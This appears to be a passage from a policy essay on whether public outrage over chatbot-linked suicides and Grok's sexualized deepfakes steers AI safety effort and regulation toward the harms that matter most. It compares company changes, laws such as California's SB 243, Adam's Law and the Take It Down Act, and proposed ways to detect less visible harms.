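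Nobody appears to have measured whether coverage of chatbot deaths has affected the number of suicides, and a small effect would be very hard to detect. About 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year, or roughly 4,100 a month. If a widely read story about one death raised the monthly number by 0.1% for one month, about four more people would die. If it lowered the number by the same amount, it would save about four people, which it might do by persuading a few readers to call a crisis line or by alerting parents to an app that they, like Setzer's parents, would not have known to ask about.

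## Does outrage send safety effort where it prevents most harm?

Coverage of chatbot deaths may prevent or cause a few deaths among its readers, but it can have a much larger effect by changing what companies and governments do. Within two years of Megan Garcia's lawsuit, OpenAI had built parental controls, Character.AI had barred minors from open-ended chats and California had passed two laws on companion chatbots. Whether these measures were a good use of safety effort depends on how much harm each prevents for its cost, and a smaller harm can be the better target. Suppose $10 million could prevent 30% of the deaths from a harm that kills 100 people a year, or 1% of the deaths from one that kills 1,000. Spending it on the smaller harm would save 30 lives instead of 10.

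### Changes to ChatGPT

OpenAI had started some of its mental health work before Adam Raine's parents sued on August 26, 2025, though the lawsuit may have sped it up. OpenAI said in October that it was already working on better tests of how its models respond to distress when it launched GPT-5 earlier in August. More than 170 mental health experts helped with the update that followed on October 3.

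Judging by the dates, the scandal had more to do with the protections for teenagers. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) came out on September 16, the day Garcia and other parents testified in the Senate. It described a plan to estimate users' ages and said the company would put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these conflict. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) followed on September 29, five weeks after the suit. The company may already have had unannounced plans for both, but its product team clearly moved faster after August than before.

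The changes to testing may last longer than either. OpenAI said in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests, so later models will have to take those tests even if newspapers lose interest. Its *Update on mental health-related work* describes further tests that simulate long conversations, in which the safeguards had been weakest. Parents with linked accounts could already receive an alert if their teenager seemed to be in acute distress, and OpenAI now also lets anyone over 18 name a "Trusted Contact" to receive one.

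OpenAI's figures on the October update measure only the chatbot's replies, so there is no good evidence yet that fewer users come to harm. Parental controls protect only teenagers whose parents know to link the accounts.

### Changes to Grok

X's restrictions on Grok are the clearest case of outrage changing a product. Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that the restrictions followed a global backlash. Nobody has produced a plan for them that predates the backlash.

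They also seem to have partly worked. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates algorithms, examined about 20,000 images that Grok posted on X between December 25 and January 1. Its *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* reported that 53% of them showed people in minimal attire. By January 13 and 14 the share was below 10%, according to its *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). X didn't announce its ban on undressing real people until January 14, so the limits Musk had imposed by January 9 probably caused much of the drop.

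On Grok's own website and app, however, AI Forensics found that people could still make far more explicit pictures, including full nudity. In a think tank's analysis from mid-January, most of the user-generated content showed nudity or sexual activity (Desmarais, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*). Reuters also found that Grok was still sexualizing people without their consent, as summarized in the OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026).

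The abuse on X also continued. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, sampled two million public conversations with Grok between February 19 and March 27. They used a vision-language model and human annotators to examine about 50,000 of them in which Grok had made an image. Roughly 3% of these produced a sexualized image of a real person without consent, and the abuse showed no sign of dying out during the five weeks. Nearly a quarter of the targets were private individuals. AI Forensics' 10% counted all scantily dressed people, real or invented, so the two figures are not comparable. The 3% may be too low, since about 1,400 conversations had images that were no longer available, possibly because X had removed them.

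X thus reduced the publicly visible abuse. Nobody outside xAI can count what users make in the app, so total abuse could have fallen a lot or hardly at all.

### California's chatbot laws

State Senator Steve Padilla proposed California's companion chatbot bill, SB 243, on January 30, 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025). Garcia had sued three months earlier, and the Raines sued seven months later. Padilla cited a Florida teenager's death as a reason for the bill in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *Companion chatbots* (2025). Garcia testified for the bill at several hearings. After Raine's death became public, Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about it, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Few AI laws have such a well-documented origin in one case. New York had already enacted similar rules that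 year, though also after Garcia's suit, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025).

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) on October 13, after legislators had removed several of its stronger provisions.

| Provision | March 2025 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on unpredictable rewards and other ways of increasing use | Yes | No |
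| Regular audits by a third party | Yes | No |
| Reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human | All users | Users known to be minors |
| Report how often users showed suicidal thoughts | Yes | No, only how often the company referred users to crisis services |
| Report how often a chatbot brought up suicide | Yes | No, only the company's procedures for preventing it |
| Right of injured users to sue | Yes | Yes |

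The early version would have made companies report how often their chatbots brought up suicide. This would have been the most useful of the deleted counts, because the lawsuits accuse chatbots of encouraging suicide. The final law requires companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but not to report the results.

California restored the audits a year later, when Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026. Companies must determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Under the state's proposed rules, only asking users how old they are will not be enough, which addresses Kentucky's complaint about Character.AI. In October, New York banned 12 categories of unsafe features for minors, such as chatbots that pretend to be human (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI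 chatbot safety bill*). New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and most of Adam's Law in July, so it is too early to look for results.

The FTC opened its inquiry into seven chatbot companies on September 11, 2025, about two weeks after the Raine suit. Reuters had reported in August that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and that report may have mattered as much as the suit. The inquiry is a study and imposes no penalties by itself. The agency began a similar study of social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report almost four years later.

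### The Take It Down Act

The main American law on sexual deepfakes is older than the Grok scandal. Senator Ted Cruz unveiled the Take It Down Act on June 18, 2024, according to a photo caption in ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. Cruz credited Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had made fake nudes of her in 2023. Snapchat had left the pictures up for months until Cruz's office intervened. President Trump signed the law on May 19, 2025. It immediately made publishing such images a federal crime and gave platforms a year to set up a way to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

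The FTC (2026) began enforcing the 48-hour rule on a date that Congress had set long before people used Grok to make images of others undressed. A day later, the FTC sent warnings to 12 companies that offer nudify tools. The companies face penalties of up to $53,088 per offense, the ABA Journal reported. The scandal may have made the agency more eager to enforce the law, but it would have had to do so anyway.

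The outrage over Grok had more effect on measures that were already approved or under consideration. In January 2026 the British government announced that it would bring into force an offense of creating intimate images without consent, which Parliament had approved the year before. Minnesota legislators, who had been considering a ban on nudification technology since 2025, passed one in 2026, and xAI sued to block it. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, despises nudify apps but thinks xAI is right that the ban is so broad it is unconstitutional. If a court agrees, Minnesota will have used a period of public support to pass a law that protects nobody.

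#### Whether deepfakes became rarer

The only careful evaluation so far, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), found no decline after the House of Representatives passed the Act on April 28, 2025. It covered 4chan and two other forums that it does not name. MrDeepfakes, a large deepfake site, shut down a week after the vote because a service provider had dropped it, so the study measures the combined effect of the two events.

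For each forum, the researchers estimated how many deepfake posts would have appeared without the vote by combining the forum's other pornographic sections, weighted to track the deepfake section before the vote. They took the difference between actual and expected posts afterward as the effect. On the first unnamed forum, the deepfake section had about 737 more posts a week than expected. When they repeated the calculation for each of the 26 other sections as if the law had targeted it, none diverged as much. 4chan's request board, where 86% of a sample of opening posts asked for sexual fakes, had about 3,300 more posts a week than expected. On the other unnamed forum, posts labeled "AI-generated" rose, while those labeled "Fakes" or "Celebrities" did not change significantly.

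Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro think users moved from one site to another. That can't easily explain the whole increase, since MrDeepfakes averaged only about 134 posts a week over its seven years. Better image generators are another likely cause. The comparison sections held mostly ordinary pornography, which these tools did less to promote, so the deepfake sections could have grown faster without any law. The rise on the first forum also began in March, before the vote.

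The data end in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to remove images. The study is therefore evidence that the threat of a law and the loss of one site did not deter people, but it can't show whether the 48-hour rule works. Fontana and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on X which suggests that the rule might work. Researchers posted AI-generated nudes of invented people and reported some as nonconsensual and others as copyright violations. X removed none of the images reported as nonconsensual within three weeks, but it quickly removed those reported as copyright violations, for which it could already be held liable under federal law. Repeating the experiment now would be an inexpensive way to test the Act.

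By July 2026, federal prosecutors had won three cases involving nudified or otherwise manipulated images, all against men who had targeted several women, according to Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026). According to the report that article summarizes, the law was unlikely to reach people who target one ex-girlfriend or classmate. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) recommends stricter rules for the payment processors, model hosts and file-sharing services that the whole trade relies on, because a forum is easier for users to replace.

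### Effort on less visible harms

No major AI company appears to publish its safety spending by type of harm, and governments rarely publish theirs. Test scores are a rough substitute. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5 before and after the October 2025 update covers many kinds of forbidden content. Subtracting each score from 1 gives the share of difficult test cases the model failed.

| Test | Failed, August | Failed, October | Change in failures |
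|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 72.7% | 7.4% | −90% |
| Sexual exploitation | 21.5% | 9.0% | −58% |
| Help with nonviolent crime | 28.0% | 20.0% | −29% |
| Personal data | 12.4% | 9.2% | −26% |
| Threatening hate speech | 22.0% | 20.9% | −5% |

Scores on mental health improved most, as one would expect from an update designed for it. The model still failed a fifth of the hard cases on nonviolent crime, the category that would include helping a scammer write a script. These scores are only weak evidence of where the effort went, because some problems are harder to fix than others.

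Wrong medical advice got attention even though no scandal or famous death prompted it. In May 2025, three months before the Raine suit, OpenAI published HealthBench, a test made up of 5,000 health conversations and built with 262 doctors. OpenAI wants people to use ChatGPT for health questions, and they will stop if they catch it making mistakes. The company also publishes reports on scammers and other criminals it has banned, but it has less commercial reason to protect people who receive messages written with ChatGPT and never use it themselves.

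The US government has put modest resources into fighting AI fraud. In April 2024, the FTC announced the winners of a contest for ideas to stop voice cloning, which offered $35,000 in prizes. In September 2026, it asked the public whether its impersonation rule should cover how platforms optimize ads, which can spread scams. Its chairman had told Congress in 2025 that he wanted to cut the staff from about 1,300 to about 1,100. Fewer people now have to handle chatbots, deepfakes and fraud, and a new duty with a 48-hour deadline is hard to postpone.

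Rules on automated decisions have fared worst. In 2024, Colorado passed a law requiring companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by software used in important decisions, such as those about housing, jobs and insurance. In the last week of August 2025, just as the Raine suit became national news, the legislature delayed the law's start from February to June 2026. Eichen and Leong mention that Colorado has since passed a chatbot law with age checks.

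A law may do little if officials wait for complaints before enforcing it. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have certain hiring software audited for bias. The city department in charge relied on complaints to find cases, but rejected applicants seldom know enough to complain. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the department had received two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

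A chatbot company loses customers if its product frightens parents or gives bad advice, but Mary Louis was never a customer of the company that scored her. People in her position depend almost entirely on regulators for protection, and regulators were under little pressure to act.

### What company safety frameworks put first

AI companies do not prioritize any of these harms in the documents where they promise to hold back dangerous models. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, ten months before Garcia sued. The April 2025 version concentrated on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks have also focused on weapons and on AI that speeds up AI research, among other dangers.

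OpenAI defined "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The $893 million in AI-related losses reported to the FBI for 2025 is far below that threshold, as are the 720 additional deaths a year that would result if ChatGPT raised its users' suicide risk by 1%. Its framework also favored harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy, which leaves out even large harms that build up slowly, such as the thousands of deaths that bad medical advice could cause over a decade.

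The list thus came from the companies' own assessments of what future models might do, and public scandals had little influence on it. OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category in April 2025 and chose to handle it through its usage rules and other policies. The companies have a reasonable argument for leaving consumer harms out of the frameworks, because it would be too late to fix a product after a catastrophe, whereas OpenAI was able to repair ChatGPT after the lawsuits. Consumer harms also have their own tests and rules. But those rules are easier to change quietly than a published promise to delay a release, so preventing consumer harms depends more on outside pressure.

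### The argument that alarm wastes effort

Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, made the classic case against regulation driven by alarm in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). In his account, a frightened public pushes Congress to write rigid laws, agencies apply them using cautious guesses where the science is uncertain, and the agencies' warnings frighten the public again. He argued that hazards get onto the agenda almost at random, and that agencies then go too far in trying to reduce them.

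Breyer's best-known example came from a case he had heard about a toxic waste site in New Hampshire. The site was already clean enough for children to safely eat small amounts of its dirt 70 days a year. The government wanted one company to pay about $9.3 million for further cleanup, which would raise the number of safe days to 245. No children played there, because the site was a swamp. Breyer wanted a small group of respected civil servants to compare risks across agencies and move money to where it would save more lives.

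In a 1995 paper, Tammy Tengs and colleagues collected cost estimates for 587 ways of saving lives in the United States and calculated what each cost per year of life saved. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life. The median cost was about $19,000 for medical treatments, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. In a follow-up paper on 185 of the measures, Tengs and John Graham calculated that spending the same money better could save about 60,000 more lives a year.

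The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling found a serious problem with how people used these figures. Of the 90 environmental measures in the follow-up paper, 79 had never taken effect, so much of the money supposedly wasted had never been spent. Agencies had often rejected the extremely expensive options, as Breyer would have wished. The calculations also ignored nonfatal illnesses and damage to nature, and they discounted future lives, which makes preventing a slow cancer seem less worthwhile. Her criticism doesn't change the finding that costs vary widely, but it removes most of the evidence that public alarm had led governments to choose the most expensive measures.

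Nobody can yet place AI safeguards on such a scale. Imagine that a system for detecting users in crisis costs $50 million a year, and that each person it saves lives another 40 years. If it prevents 100 suicides a year, it costs $12,500 per year of life:

$50,000,000 ÷ (100 × 40) = $12,500

That would be cheaper than the median medical treatment. If it prevents only one, the cost is $1.25 million, and the money would do more good almost anywhere else in medicine.

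The waste Breyer described came mostly from trying to remove the last traces of a hazard that was already under control. OpenAI was still making the easy improvements, since its first serious attempt cut failures on its mental health tests by 90% in less than two months. Breyer's complaint about how regulators choose which hazards to address fits AI better. California has written two laws about the kind of product that Setzer and Raine used, and how soon tenants get similar protection may depend on whether one tenant's case becomes widely known.

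### Scandals as openings for wider protection

The political scientist Thomas Birkland defined a "focusing event" as a sudden, uncommon event that does harm or shows that greater harm is possible, and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. In *After Disaster* (1997), he argued that such events help groups that already want change. Congress had debated liability for oil spills since the 1970s without agreeing on a law. The *Exxon Valdez* spill ended the deadlock, and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required new tankers using any American port, not only those in Alaska, to have double hulls.

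By this account, a scandal has the most effect when a plan already exists, so it is often a mistake to ask which of the two caused a measure. Britain's deepfake offense and OpenAI's mental health tests both fit this pattern. The theory also suggests why publicity does so little to reduce harm from tenant screening. Housing advocates have plans, but a refusal letter is not an event that everyone hears about on the same day.

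Some scandals have led to protection well beyond the original harm. After the Triangle Shirtwaist factory fire killed 146 garment workers in New York in 1911, the state set up a commission that also investigated sanitation, child labor and working hours. Its work led to more than 30 new laws. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire got robocalls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Within weeks the Federal Communications Commission, which had opened an inquiry into the subject before the calls, ruled that robocalls with AI-generated voices are illegal without the recipient's consent. The ruling applies to fraud as well as politics.

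The response can also stay narrow. In 1987 a Washington newspaper published a list of videos rented by Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee. Congress responded the next year with a law protecting video rental records, but there was no general federal privacy rule for medical records until much later.

Adam's Law falls somewhere between these cases. Before releasing a chatbot to children, a company must assess the risks of physical, psychological and financial harm, privacy intrusions and unlawful discrimination. Legislators looked beyond Raine's case, since nobody claimed that ChatGPT had defrauded him or discriminated against him. But the law covers only companion chatbots and mainly protects children, so it won't help an elderly patient whose insurer uses an algorithm or a parent who hears a cloned voice on the phone.

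### Proposed remedies

Researchers and campaigners have proposed several ways to find harms that do not produce scandals. Each deals with a different reason for silence.

| Remedy | Cause of neglect it addresses | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report incidents | Companies keep evidence to themselves | Harm the company cannot see |
| Regular surveys of the public | Victims do not complain | Harm that victims do not recognize |
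| Register of suspected cases | Nobody connects scattered cases | How common the harm is |
| Researchers' access to usage data | Outsiders have no baseline | What happens after the user logs off |
| Testing with matched applicants | Victims cannot compare their treatment | Harm that does not depend on who is asking |

The European Union requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models to report serious incidents. A 2025 California law places a similar duty on the largest developers, but it is aimed mainly at catastrophes and loss of control. A duty for consumer chatbots would need a threshold, because more than a million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and no agency could read that many reports. Companies could report the deaths and serious injuries they learn about and give only totals for other incidents. This would do the most to weaken companies'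 control over which harms become known.

Surveys can reveal much harm that official complaints miss. The national crime survey in England and Wales began asking about fraud and computer misuse in 2015. Including these offenses raised its estimate from about 6 million crimes a year to almost 12 million. A similar survey on AI could ask people whether they acted on a chatbot's advice and what happened next. It would reveal less about automated refusals, because applicants can't report harm they don't know about.

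A register of suspected harms would suit wrong medical advice from AI. British doctors have been able to report suspected side effects of medicines through the Yellow Card scheme since 1964, and patients can now do so too, without needing proof. With a similar register for AI, the Seattle doctors could have reported their bromide case by filling out a form. But such registers attract reports about whatever is in the news, so this one would reproduce some of the uneven attention it is meant to correct.

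Access to usage data would help researchers most in studying whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides, provided they could link the data to death records without exposing anyone's conversations. European law has let approved researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms since October 2025, and legislators could write a similar rule for chatbots.

Harm to tenants and patients has to be detected another way, because neither a survey nor a company's incident report will reveal a refusal that looks normal to everyone involved. American housing investigators have long sent out pairs of applicants who differ only in race, and the volunteers who compared Instacart prices used a similar method. A regulator could submit thousands of matched applications to screening software and publish the results every year. Newspapers would then have a date, a named company and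 a number to report, without waiting for someone like Mary Louis to sue.
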